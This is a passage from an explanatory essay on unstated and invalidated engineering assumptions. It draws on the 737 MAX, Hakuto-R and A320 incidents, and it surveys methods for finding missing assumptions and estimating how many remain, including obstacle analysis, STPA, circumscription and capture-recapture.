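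The tests therefore also relied on the assumption that these other effects would not change how quickly the pilots recognised the movement. The NTSB did not find the effects in the part of the safety assessment that it reviewed. A trace from each of the four written assumptions to the simulator sessions would have looked complete. Only someone who traced in the other direction, from "unwanted MCAS activation" to its possible causes and then to their other effects in the cockpit, would have noticed that the tests left those effects out.

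Certification rules made this harder. For an aircraft based on an older type, reviewers look at what has changed and the areas the change affects. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors and MCAS did not affect them, so neither criterion covered them, even though MCAS relied on their readings. JATR members recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the review. In traceability terms, reviewers would also follow the links into a changed item.

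Boeing had also carried over assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews respond to a false angle-of-attack reading. With MCAS, such a reading could now move the stabiliser too. JATR found that this invalidated the older assumptions under certain conditions, and that Boeing had not formally validated them for reuse. They may well have been adequate for the 737 NG, so they count as assumptions that became false through change.

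### A safety assessment that stopped at Revision C

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. During flight tests it extended the system to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit on a single movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The requirements document for the software passed through several revisions:

| Revision | Content | Safety analysis |
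|---|---|---|
| C | High-speed values only | Yes |
| D | Low-speed values added | None on record |
| E | The version the FAA certified | None on record |

JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the safety assessment did not need revising. The NTSB adds that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator after the March 2016 change, and that the classification stayed the same. Both accounts can be true if Boeing repeated the simulator session without revising the safety assessment, but an outsider who read only the assessment would not have known that the system had changed.

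A suspect-link check would have caught the mismatch. If the safety assessment had been linked to the requirements, Revisions D and E would each have raised a flag. An engineer could have cleared each flag by writing "high speed is the critical case", but the reason would then have been a written claim that an FAA specialist could read and dispute.

Boeing also judged that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. If the pilots undo only part of each movement, the remainder adds up. FAA (2021) listed repeated commands as its second safety issue, after the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor.

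Boeing kept its assumptions in internal "coordination sheets" and its requirements in various places, including a database called DOORS. JATR members concluded that the assumptions were not directly visible from the system requirements, and that no obvious feedback loop ensured they stayed valid. The database contained some notes that read like requirements, but Boeing had not marked them as items to verify. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, late in the process, while the details and important assumptions stayed in the sheets.

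Boeing employees also did most of the reviewing. The FAA had initially kept safety-critical documents about MCAS for its own review, but then delegated them to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing's organisation of authorised employees had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but separate groups each received only fragments of the information. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight manual in early 2016, around the time of Revision D, so the FAA pilots who decided what training crews needed were not fully aware of the system. The team believed that the FAA would probably have demanded a special analysis if it had been fully informed.

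### Changes to the rules

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. One was for tools and methods to validate assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures, and another was for rules requiring their use. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews experienced.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to write rules for manufacturers that modify an existing airliner. Under these rules, manufacturers must assess how each significant change affects the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, and update the assessment after later changes. They must also give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment and make the documents traceable. The Act also requires manufacturers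 to disclose the details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. In August 2024 the FAA finished revising its system safety rule, based on proposals that a working group had made in 2001. JATR members had urged the FAA to complete the revision quickly.

The act addresses most of the missing links described above. But a manufacturer could comply with a traceability rule by linking each assumption to official guidance, as Boeing could have done. The requirement for realistic response times is probably more important because it concerns the evidence behind the assumptions.

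### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R lunar lander in the Atlas crater. The software estimated the lander's altitude and filtered out any sensor measurement that differed from the estimate by more than a set threshold. The designers had added this filter so that the lander could keep working if the sensor failed.

As the lander flew over the crater's rim, the ground dropped away by about three kilometres and the measured altitude jumped. The measurement was correct, but the filter rejected the sensor's readings from then on. The software's estimated altitude reached zero while the lander was still about five kilometres up. The lander continued to descend slowly until it ran out of propellant and fell.

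The filter treated a large, sudden difference as a sign of a faulty sensor. Like the shutdown rule on Ariane 5, it was sensible for broken hardware but mishandled a correct reading in a situation its designers had not considered. The threshold was a number in the software, and the number alone did not show which terrain it allowed for. ispace had changed the landing site after its critical design review in early 2021, and it concluded that its simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the route. ispace had overall responsibility for the mission, and Draper, an American laboratory, supplied the landing software, so the assumption about terrain concerned both ispace's choice of site and Draper's code.

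If a "justified by" link had connected the threshold to a terrain profile, the link would have become suspect when ispace changed the landing site. The profile would have had to cover the approach route as well as the site, because the crater floor is fairly flat. If the engineers had linked the threshold to "landing site terrain", a reviewer could have checked the new site, found it smooth and cleared the suspect flag.

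### The A320 computers and corrupted data

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark dropped its nose without any command from the pilots, and more than a dozen people needed treatment after it diverted to Tampa. Four weeks later Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that about 6,000 aircraft could need a change. Regulators ordered airlines to act before the next flight. The European regulator said a malfunction in an elevator and aileron computer, which converts the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces, may have contributed to the nose drop.

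The manufacturer named this as the suspected cause before any investigator had published a finding. For most aircraft, airlines only had to return to an earlier version of the software, which suggests that a later version had lost some protection against corrupted data. If so, the false assumption was that the software would still detect or tolerate such data after the update. Thales, which makes the computer, said that its hardware met Airbus's specification and that it was not responsible for the software in question.

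A proof about the software might not have helped, because it might have assumed that the hardware worked correctly, as seL4's proofs do. The useful link would connect the safety assessment's claim about corrupted data to the code that detects or corrects the corruption, so that an engineer changing that code would see which claim depended on it. It is not clear from Airbus's announcement whether the company had such a link.

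### Hindsight and the missing denominator

Each link proposed above was chosen by someone who already knew which assumption had failed. An engineer on Ariane 5 in 1995 had thousands of assumptions to consider. Lions acknowledges that reviewers on a programme of that size successfully handle "literally thousands of problems and potential failures" and that errors of this type are hard to find.

The MAX is direct evidence of the difficulty. American, European and Canadian authorities had reviewed Boeing's development process before the accidents. JATR members describe their work as a more focused, "event-driven" supplement to those reviews, and they knew from the accidents where to look. The assumptions about pilots had also been used on other models in years when airliners worldwide had one fatal crash for every two and a half to three million flights. A reviewer who challenged those assumptions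 in 2015 would have had to argue against that record.

Researchers also cannot use accident reports to work out how often trace links lead reviewers to false assumptions or raise false alarms. If links had led reviewers to 900 of a project's 1,000 false assumptions, an accident report would describe one of the other 100, and it would read much the same if links had led them to only ten. To compare projects with and without links, researchers would need records of the problems that reviewers caught in time and how they caught them. Records of the thousands of problems handled on Ariane 5 would be a good place to start, if they survive.

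The objection that these links are obvious only in hindsight is weaker for some than for others. The Ariane engineers found seven variables at risk and protected four, which left only three justifications to check, and they could have asked which trajectory each one relied on without knowing what would happen. Anyone comparing the MAX's safety assessment with its certified software could have seen that the assessment stopped at Revision C and the software was Revision E. A link from an altitude filter to the rim of a crater is easy to propose after the crash, but there is no reason to think that most engineers would have recorded it beforehand.

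| Assumption | State before the accident | Written down? | Linked to what relied on it? | Reviewers | What made it false | Link that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5: the horizontal bias fits into 16 bits | Made false by reuse | Yes, but obscured in the documentation | Not in the code | Project partners at several levels | A faster build-up of horizontal velocity | Conversion justified by the launcher's trajectory |
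| Ariane 5: an error means a random hardware fault | Never stated | Apparently not | No | Nobody, as an assumption | The same software in both units | Satisfaction argument for guidance after one error |
| 737 MAX: pilots respond immediately and correctly | Stated without evidence | Yes | Yes, but in sheets separate from the requirements | Mostly Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Crews responded late or only in part | Assumption verified by studies of airline pilots |
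| 737 MAX: other alerts do not delay recognition | Never stated | Apparently not | No | Nobody, as an assumption | The faulty sensor set off several alerts | Hazard to its causes, and from these to their other effects |
| 737 MAX: crews handle a false sensor reading as on earlier models | Made false by change | Yes | Carried over from earlier programmes | Mostly Boeing staff acting for the FAA | MCAS, and its extension to low speeds | Safety assessment to the current software requirements |
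| Hakuto-R: a sudden difference in altitude means a faulty sensor | Made false by change | Only as a threshold, as far as is known | Not known | ispace, with overall responsibility | A new landing site beyond a high crater rim | Threshold justified by terrain along the route |
| A320: the software tolerates corrupted data (suspected) | Possibly made false by an update | Not known | Not known | Not known | Possibly a loss of protection in newer software | Safety claim to the code that detects corruption |

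## Methods for finding assumptions nobody has written down

Trace links connect only what someone has recorded, so they could not have led a reviewer to the unstated assumptions behind the Ariane 5 and 737 MAX accidents. Engineers can search for such assumptions by calculating with a formal model or by organising a discussion among people who know the system.

### Obstacle analysis

Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, in *Generating obstacle conditions for requirements completeness*, attribute many missing requirements to a natural tendency to imagine systems in which the software and its surroundings always behave as expected. Obstacle analysis corrects for this by taking each ideal statement and searching for ways it could fail. The definition comes from van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*. Let G be a requirement or an assumption, and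 let Dom be the facts already recorded about the domain. A condition O is an obstacle to G if

1. O and Dom together imply that G is false, and
2. O is consistent with Dom.

The second condition excludes failures that cannot happen. Suppose G requires an alarm to sound whenever a device is running and its pressure is too low. An engineer might worry that the alarm stays silent during start-up. If Dom rules out a device starting up and running at the same time, a silent alarm during start-up is not an obstacle to G.

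Van Lamsweerde and Letier apply the method to one half of the Warsaw assumption, that if the aircraft is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning:

1. Negate the assumption. At some moment the aircraft is moving on the runway and its wheels are not turning.
2. Look for conditions that must hold for wheels to turn. Dom lists three: the wheels are out, they are not blocked, and they are not aquaplaning.
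3. Reverse one of these facts. If wheels must not be aquaplaning in order to turn, then aquaplaning wheels do not turn.
4. Substitute the cause for the effect. The candidate obstacle is "the aircraft is moving on the runway and aquaplaning".
5. Check that this can happen, for example by describing a landing in heavy rain.

The other two facts give the obstacles "moving on the runway with the wheels not out" and "moving on the runway with the wheels blocked". An engineer can repeat the substitution to get a more specific obstacle. If Dom also includes the fact that deep water and high speed cause aquaplaning, the obstacle becomes a fast landing in deep water. An airport can measure the depth of the water, so a pilot can avoid landing fast in it.

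The same steps work on the other half of the assumption, that if the wheels are turning, the aircraft is moving on the runway. Its negation is that the wheels are turning and the aircraft is not moving on the runway. An aircraft moving on the runway must be on the ground, so one obstacle is "the wheels are turning in the air". This happens just after take-off, because the wheels keep spinning for a short time after they leave the ground. This half of the assumption is therefore also false, and the textbook rule would briefly allow reverse thrust in flight.

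### When a list of obstacles is complete

Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a set of obstacles complete if G must hold whenever none of them occurs. To test the three runway obstacles, they consider the remaining case, in which the aircraft is moving on the runway and its wheels are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning, but not turning. If Dom contains the statement that wheels always turn in these conditions, this case is impossible and the set is complete. Otherwise the engineers have to keep looking for causes.

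The remaining case may be the most useful result for an auditor, because it can be put to a specialist as a short question. A landing-gear engineer might reply that a wheel also has to touch the ground. At Warsaw the left wheels touched down late, although they were out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. If an aircraft with only one leg on the ground counts as "on the runway", the statement that makes the set complete is false, and a team that added it to Dom without asking would have stopped searching too early.

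The method therefore depends on what Dom already contains. It finds aquaplaning only because someone recorded that wheels do not turn while aquaplaning. Van Lamsweerde and Letier accept this and suggest starting with a small Dom, then asking experts for more conditions as the analysis proceeds. An expert can probably answer "What must be true for a wheel to turn?" more easily than "What have we forgotten?"

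The search can also lead outside the apparent subject of a project. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. Negating this assumption and looking for other causes leads to the air conditioning, which also raises the engine speed. On a hot day, the car could release the brake while the driver was waiting on a hill. Domain experts judge how likely and serious each obstacle is. The designers can then change the rule, for example by giving the driver a button to release the brake.

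Assumptions about what people believe need the same scrutiny as assumptions about physical parts such as wheels. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's example of a meeting scheduler, people who are invited and free are supposed to attend. People go on the date they have in mind, so one obstacle is that a participant has the wrong date in mind. From such cases they derive a checklist for any person or device that has to monitor something. The information may be unavailable, late or wrong, and wrong information may have been incorrect from the start, corrupted on the way or out of date. The 737 MAX sensor is an example of information that was incorrect from the start, and the suspected fault in the A320 computers is an example of corruption. Van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that the checklist is less accurate than the formal procedure and does not guarantee correct or complete results. However, Alrajeh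 and colleagues describe the formal techniques as either limited in applicability or costly.

### Calculating the weakest assumption

Obstacle analysis starts from a stated assumption. An alternative is to start from the component and the requirement, and calculate what must be true of the component's environment. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, by Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, presents such a method, developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. Model checkers normally test a component in an environment that can do anything, and they often find a failure that the developers consider unrealistic. The developers then try one assumption after another until the failure disappears. The algorithm instead reports that the component is safe in every environment, safe in none, or safe in exactly those environments that satisfy an assumption it generates.

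In one small example, a program called Writer changes shared data. Writer takes a lock, writes, stops writing and releases the lock, and only one program can hold the lock at a time. Another program, which nobody has described, uses the same data. The requirement is that the two programs never write at the same time.

1. Combine Writer, the lock and the requirement into one model, with an error state for any violation. Hide Writer's own actions, because the other program cannot control them.
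2. Propagate errors backwards. If Writer's hidden actions can lead from some state to the error, treat that state as an error too. For example, if the other program releases the lock while it is still writing, nothing has gone wrong yet, but Writer can now take the lock and start writing.
3. Remove the actions that lead to an error. What remains is the assumption.

The table shows what the other program can do in each state after the second step.

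| State of the other program | Take the lock | Start writing | Stop writing | Release the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: does not hold the lock | Go to B | Error | Error | Cannot happen |
| B: holds the lock, not writing | Cannot happen | Go to C | Error | Go to A |
| C: holds the lock, writing | Cannot happen | Error | Go to B | Error |

In state A, starting to write does not always cause a clash, since Writer may be idle, but it still counts as an error because the other program cannot prevent Writer from starting. "Stop writing" is an error in A and B because the requirement does not allow a program to stop before it has started. The assumption does not restrict actions marked "cannot happen", because the lock already rules them out. The remaining moves give the ordinary rule that a program must take the lock before writing and stop writing before releasing it.

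Giannakopoulou and colleagues prove that this is the weakest possible assumption, meaning that an environment can cause a failure if and only if it violates it. For an auditor, this is better than a handwritten assumption, which may be too weak to support the requirement or stricter than necessary.

They tried the method on the software that carries out plans on K9, an experimental Mars rover. For one component, they expected the assumption that other components must hold a lock whenever they use a shared variable. The generated assumption was weaker, because it also took into account which values the variable could have while another component held the lock. For a second requirement, a developer suspected a violation but could not produce one. From a model with 524 states, the method generated an assumption with seven. It required other components to take a lock before reading a variable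 and to keep it until they had cleared the variable. The rest of the design satisfied this assumption, which made the developers more confident in the design.

The textbook runway rule illustrates the method, using logic in place of sequences of actions. The specification is that reverse thrust is available if and only if the sensors give pulses, and half of the requirement is that reverse thrust is available whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. The weakest assumption under which the specification guarantees this half is that the sensors give pulses whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. An auditor could derive this assumption without seeing the modeller's world model, whether or not the modeller had written it down.

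The result does not mention wheels or water because a generated assumption can refer only to the actions through which the component interacts with its environment and those named in the requirement. It specifies precisely what the environment must do, but not when the environment might fail to do it. Obstacle analysis could start from the generated assumption to identify those cases.

The algorithm handles requirements that something bad never happens, but not requirements that something good eventually happens. In the worst case, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the model, although this did not happen on the rover. The algorithm can also generate a useless assumption, for example that the environment holds a lock forever, which suggests a fault in the component itself. When engineers cannot know the environment in advance, Giannakopoulou and colleagues propose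 checking the assumption while the system runs and taking special action if the assumption fails.

### Departures that a system tolerates

An assumption can also come from leaving a behavior out of the model of the environment. If a model of a nurse has no step for correcting a typing mistake, a proof based on it assumes that nurses do not correct mistakes, but that assumption is not written down as a statement. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) exposes such assumptions by computing a design's robustness, defined as the largest set of departures from the expected environment under which a requirement still holds.

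One example resembles the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaws caused fatal overdoses. The operator selects X-rays or a weaker electron beam, presses Enter and fires. In X-ray mode, a device called a spreader must be in the beam's path to reduce its effect on the patient. The design is safe if the operator follows these steps. But suppose the operator selects X-rays by mistake, presses the Up key, selects the electron beam, presses Enter and fires. The machine may still be switching modes, and the patient could receive an X-ray beam without the spreader. In a revised design, the operator can fire only after the switch is complete. The tool compares the two designs and lists sequences of actions that are safe in the new one but not in the old one, including the operator's correction.

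Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, represent a departure from the environment model as a set of extra transitions. Their algorithm finds every maximal set that the system tolerates. They compared the Therac-25 with its predecessor, the Therac-20, whose hardware interlocks prevented it from firing an X-ray until the protective part was in place. Ordinary verification found both machines safe when the operator made no corrections. The robustness comparison found that the Therac-20 tolerated strictly more departures, and this difference led them to the flaw in the Therac-25. Changing the software to block the keyboard until the turntable had moved made the two machines equally robust.

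The dangerous correction is from X-rays to electrons in the 2020 model, because the beam is slow to change mode, but from electrons to X-rays in the 2023 model, because the turntable is slow to move the protective part into place. Each analysis is correct for its own model. An auditor would have to find out how fast the parts of the real machine moved, because neither calculation can establish that.

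For the runway rule, a robustness analysis would show that the system does not tolerate movement along the runway without wheel pulses. It could show this even if nobody had thought of aquaplaning, provided that the model had separate variables for the aircraft's movement and the pulses. However, the method of Meira-Góes and colleagues adds transitions only between existing states, using existing actions. If the modeller had defined "moving on the runway" as "wheels turning", no added transition could represent one without the other.

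The number of possible departures is also a problem. An environment with three states and two actions has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible transitions, and so up to 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of them. Meira-Góes and colleagues avoid checking each set, but their algorithm is still exponential in the worst case. Engineers can reduce the work by excluding departures that are physically impossible or of no interest. These exclusions need to be checked too, because if someone had ruled out operators who typed faster than the turntable moved, the analysis would have missed the fatal case.

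In *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, Kang argues that engineers should consider environmental deviations throughout development because environments change over time. The project summary *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs* describes behavioral robustification, a technique for redesigning systems to tolerate more of these deviations.

### STPA

Formal methods search a model that somebody has already built. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, can begin before there is one. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for systems in which an accident can happen although every part works as designed. A team of engineers and operators usually carries it out in four steps:

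1. Agree on the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a landing aircraft that cannot stop on the runway.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, if it were given at all, if it came too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it stopped too soon or lasted too long.
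4. For each dangerous case, look for an explanation, including any reason why the controller might have a false picture of what it controls.

For the A320's thrust reversers, one dangerous missing command is "The software does not allow reverse thrust when the aircraft is on the runway." One explanation is that the software treats the aircraft as airborne. The team then has to ask how the software determines that the aircraft has landed, which leads to the shock absorbers, and when an aircraft on the runway might fail to compress them. These questions reveal the weight assumption even if nobody wrote it down. But the diagram does not contain crosswinds or fast approaches, so someone on the team has to think of them.

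The diagram can also help with the 737 MAX, because it shows pilots as controllers alongside the software. Lines from the angle-of-attack sensor to MCAS and to the cockpit warnings would show that one false reading affects both. The team would then have reason to ask what the pilots see and hear while the stabiliser is moving, which Boeing's simulator tests left out. If the diagram lacked the line to the warnings, the team could easily make the same omission as Boeing.

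STPA takes as given the list of losses, the control structure and the team's experience. It improves on an open discussion by making the team answer the same questions about every command, including those nobody was worried about. Its results are harder to check than a calculation, because two competent teams can draw different structures and stop at different explanations.

### Defeaters in assurance cases

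An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, in which evidence supports detailed claims and these support broader ones. A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. It may show that a claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the evidence is sound but does not support the claim.

The register entry for the spoiler design, which contained the claim that a landing within the speed limit compresses both main struts, gives an example of each.

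- The claim may be false, because in a crosswind the pilot may land with one wing low and one strut off the ground.
- The evidence may be unreliable, because the calculation used estimated aerodynamic figures.
- The evidence may not support the claim, because a calculation for the A320 need not hold for a new aircraft.

John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield require the argument in an assurance case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to accept the system. To meet this standard, engineers record each doubt and then answer it with evidence, change the design or argument, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

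Whether reviewers look for support or for doubts can change what they find. Someone looking for a defeater to Boeing's assumption about pilot reactions would have had reason to consult existing studies of pilots as well as the FAA guide. Those studies' findings would have raised a credible doubt.

The word "credible" also makes the standard depend on the reviewers. The experts on the Flushing line dismissed the fast-spinning axle as unrealistic, but another group might have judged differently. An assurance case can record rejected doubts and the reasons for rejecting them, so a later auditor can reopen the question, but it contains no record of doubts that nobody raised. This method takes the argument as given and depends on the knowledge and independence of the people who attack it, so a reviewer from outside the project may be more valuable than another member of the design team.

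### Language models as assumption finders

Engineers can also give a language model a specification or an assurance case and ask what would have to be true for each step to hold, or what could make the step fail. The model's answers draw on the documents it receives and its training text. This could help a team that has no landing-gear engineer or neonatal nurse, since the model may have been trained on a great deal of text about both subjects. The method doesn't help with facts that only the operators of one particular machine know and nobody has written down.

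A tool that proposes missing assumptions can be judged by its precision, the share of its proposals that are genuine, and its recall, the share of the genuine assumptions that it proposes. Suppose experts have listed 20 missing assumptions in a design, and a model makes 50 proposals, of which 15 match the list. Its recall is 75 percent and its precision is 30 percent, so a reviewer also has to read 35 proposals that don't match. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what people would find in the same time without the model.

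These figures are least reliable for the assumptions that matter most here, which are the ones the experts missed. If the model proposes a real assumption that is not on the experts' list, a simple comparison counts it as an error, so someone has to judge the unmatched proposals individually. Famous accidents are also poor tests, because the model may be repeating a textbook. Aquaplaning at Warsaw, for example, has been a teaching example for decades. A fairer test would use faults discovered after the model's training data ended, and would compare the model with human reviewers who had the same documents.

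Obstacle analysis offers a way to filter the proposals. The model would suggest conditions that must hold for a wheel to turn, a task that van Lamsweerde and Letier leave to interviews. A program could then check whether a proposed obstacle contradicts the assumption and is consistent with the recorded facts about the domain (Dom). This check can fail if Dom contains errors. For example, if Dom wrongly stated that runways are always dry, the program would reject aquaplaning as impossible, so a person should review rejected proposals as well as accepted ones.

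## Why no list of assumptions about an open world is complete

Obstacle analysis, STPA, defeaters and language models can all add entries to a list of assumptions, but an auditor cannot use any of them to tell when the list is complete. The AI researcher John McCarthy met the same difficulty in the 1970s when he tried to write everyday knowledge as logic, and he called it the qualification problem.

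### The rowboat

McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, considers a puzzle in which six people have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. A program that solves it needs a rule about boats, such as "if people get into a boat and someone moves it to the other bank, they will then be on the other bank". The rule is false for a boat that leaks or has no oars. A writer can add both exceptions, but then a critic will think of another, such as McCarthy's example of a diesel boat whose exhaust stack is blocked by a cow turd that a passing hawk dropped.

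In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy added that exceptions make a rule harder to use even if nobody objects to them. A rowing boat's oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and a rule that requires checking all this is almost impossible to use. Adding more exceptions still doesn't make the rule complete.

The Warsaw assumption that wheels turn when an aircraft moves along the runway is a rule of this kind. Obstacle analysis found three exceptions, including aquaplaning, and a landing-gear engineer might add a fourth, but that wouldn't show that the list is complete.

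### Assuming that nothing else interferes

McCarthy's solution was to leave the exception open. A boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and the program then conjectures that nothing prevents it except what the recorded facts require. He called this step circumscription. Let A(P) be the recorded facts about a property P. For any property Φ that can be written in the same language, circumscription allows the conclusion

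(A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) ⇒ P(x))) ⇒ ∀x (P(x) ⇒ Φ(x)).

In words, if Φ fits all the facts recorded about P, and everything with Φ also has P, then nothing else has P. The wheels show how this works:

1. The rule is that if an aircraft is moving on the runway and nothing prevents its wheels from turning, they turn.
2. The recorded facts are that locked brakes prevent turning and that retracted landing gear prevents turning.
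3. Let Φ be true of nothing at all. This fits the facts only if the brakes are not locked and the gear is out, because otherwise the facts require something to have the property.
4. So if the brakes are free and the gear is out, nothing prevents the wheels from turning, and they turn.

An aircraft that is aquaplaning with free brakes and its gear out meets the condition in step 3, so the conclusion in step 4 is false. As McCarthy points out, the conclusion is correct only if the facts in step 2 include everything relevant.

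The method does handle corrections well. If someone adds the fact that aquaplaning prevents turning, step 3 also requires that there is no aquaplaning, and the old conclusion no longer follows. In the textbook proof, the same addition contradicted the original assumption. Under circumscription, adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction.

Databases use a simpler version of circumscription. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes the closed-world assumption, under which a system treats a fact as false if it cannot prove it. If an airline's database has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, the system infers that there is no such flight. This can go wrong when the records contain alternatives. Suppose an engineer records that one of two sensors is faulty, without knowing which. The system cannot prove that either particular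 sensor is faulty, so it infers that both work, which contradicts the record. Under circumscription, it would infer only that exactly one of them is faulty.

Both methods replace an endless list of exceptions with one broad assumption, that nothing unlisted interferes. An auditor who treats an assumption register as complete makes the same assumption. Writing it down helps, because it can then have an owner and a review date, but that doesn't show anyone where to look for unlisted exceptions. McCarthy concedes that, read literally, "a tool works unless something prevents it" means only that the tool works unless it doesn't. seL4's broad assumption about its hardware has the same weakness.

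### Two kinds of completeness

A list can be complete relative to a fixed vocabulary, meaning it covers every case the model's terms can express. Engineers can sometimes prove this. For example, a rule with two yes-or-no inputs has four cases, and a program can check that the rule covers all four. The weakest assumption that Giannakopoulou and colleagues calculate is also complete in this sense.

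A list of assumptions is complete if it covers everything in the world that could make the requirement fail. A proof that a list is complete would need a premise such as "only these four things stop a wheel from turning". That premise is itself a claim about the world, and someone would have to show that it leaves nothing out. A list might still be complete, through luck or long experience, but a proof cannot establish that it is.

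The choice of vocabulary can make a list of assumptions look complete. McCarthy notes that the results of circumscription depend on the terms used to state the facts, and he compares choosing those terms to choosing a coordinate system in physics. If a modeller defines "moving on the runway" as "wheels turning", the list of exceptions is empty and provably complete. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, distinguishes a related assumption called domain closure, the assumption that only the things in the database exist. If a model of a landing leaves out water, domain closure amounts to assuming that the runway is dry.

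### Settings where a list can be adequate

The argument is weaker when someone controls what can happen. An airline's timetable can be complete because the airline decides which flights to schedule. Reiter considers total knowledge a reasonable assumption for most database applications, and for records of this kind he is probably right. A puzzle is also closed, but by convention. McCarthy imagines someone solving a river-crossing puzzle who suggests using a bridge, then a helicopter, and finally objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. These responses break the puzzle's conventions, but looking for a bridge would be reasonable at a real river.

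Some parts of a formal proof are closed in the same way. For example, apart from bugs in Lean itself, `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Physical barriers can also help. The incubator's limits on warming and cooling apply only when it is shut. Shutting it keeps out draughts but not direct sunlight, and nurses have to open it. Still, an auditor can inspect an incubator more easily than an open ward.

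seL4 suggests that an incomplete list can be good enough, since the defects its developers report all fall into classes that were on the list at some point. But the developers could list those classes because a kernel has few points of contact with the outside world. A car on a public road has far more, so the useful question about its list is how much is probably missing.

### Estimating from two reviewers

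Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers first applied this method to software inspections in 1992. Two reviewers' lists take the place of the two catches. Suppose the reviewers work separately on the same model. The first lists 30 assumptions and the second lists 24, with 18 in common.

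| | Second reviewer lists it | Second reviewer misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer lists it | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| First reviewer misses it | 6 | 4 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30 assumptions, or 60 percent. If the second reviewer's full list of 24 is also 60 percent of all the assumptions, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40, which is the same as 30 × 24 / 18. Together the reviewers found 36, so about four are missing. The statistician Douglas Chapman's version of this formula, which corrects for small samples, gives 31 × 25 / 19 − 1, or 39.8.

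The estimate holds only if the reviewers work independently, the model does not change between the reviews, and the assumptions are about equally easy to find. The team must also recognize when two differently worded entries state the same assumption. If it failed to match three of the 18 pairs, the overlap would fall to 15 and the estimate would rise to 48.

Shared blind spots instead make the estimate too low. Suppose there are another 20 assumptions that neither reviewer could find, because both are software engineers and the assumptions concern tyres. The two lists and the estimate of 40 would not change, but the true total would be 60.

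El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated a less extreme case. A document contained 30 defects, and each inspector had a 72 percent chance of finding each of the 10 easy ones and an 8 percent chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. On average, the pair would find about 12. Over 1,000 simulated inspections, the median estimate of the total was 13, so a typical team would have believed it had found nearly everything when it had found about 40 percent. Of the six estimators they compared, Chapman's was best overall for deciding whether to inspect a document again, but its median estimate here was 14.

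Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software projects do not fully meet its conditions. In their experiment, an adjustment based on experience improved the estimates. Such an adjustment presumably needs past reviews for which the true number of faults became known, and few projects ever learn how many assumptions they missed. Missing assumptions may also vary more than coding errors in how hard they are to find, since finding some requires knowledge of a different profession.

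An auditor can therefore treat the estimate as a rough lower limit. More review is needed if it is well above the number found, but if the two are close, the reviewers may have been thorough or may just think alike. Choosing reviewers from different professions makes it less likely that they think alike, but it can push the estimate too high. If a tyre specialist and a pilot each list mostly assumptions from their own subject, their lists will overlap little, and an overlap of six would give an estimate of 120.

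### Estimating from surprises in use

The other estimate uses events observed while a system operates. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose observers record N events and sort them into kinds, and N₁ of the kinds have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about

N₁ / N.

If we set aside one of the N events at random, its kind is absent from the rest only if that kind occurred only once, which is true of N₁ of the N events. The next event should therefore be of a new kind with probability about N₁/N, provided that it comes from the same conditions.

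Suppose a fleet of test cars records 500 surprises (events that contradict the world model) in 100,000 hours, and 15 kinds of surprise have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 15 / 500, or 3 percent. At five surprises per 1,000 hours, a new kind should appear about once every 6,700 hours.

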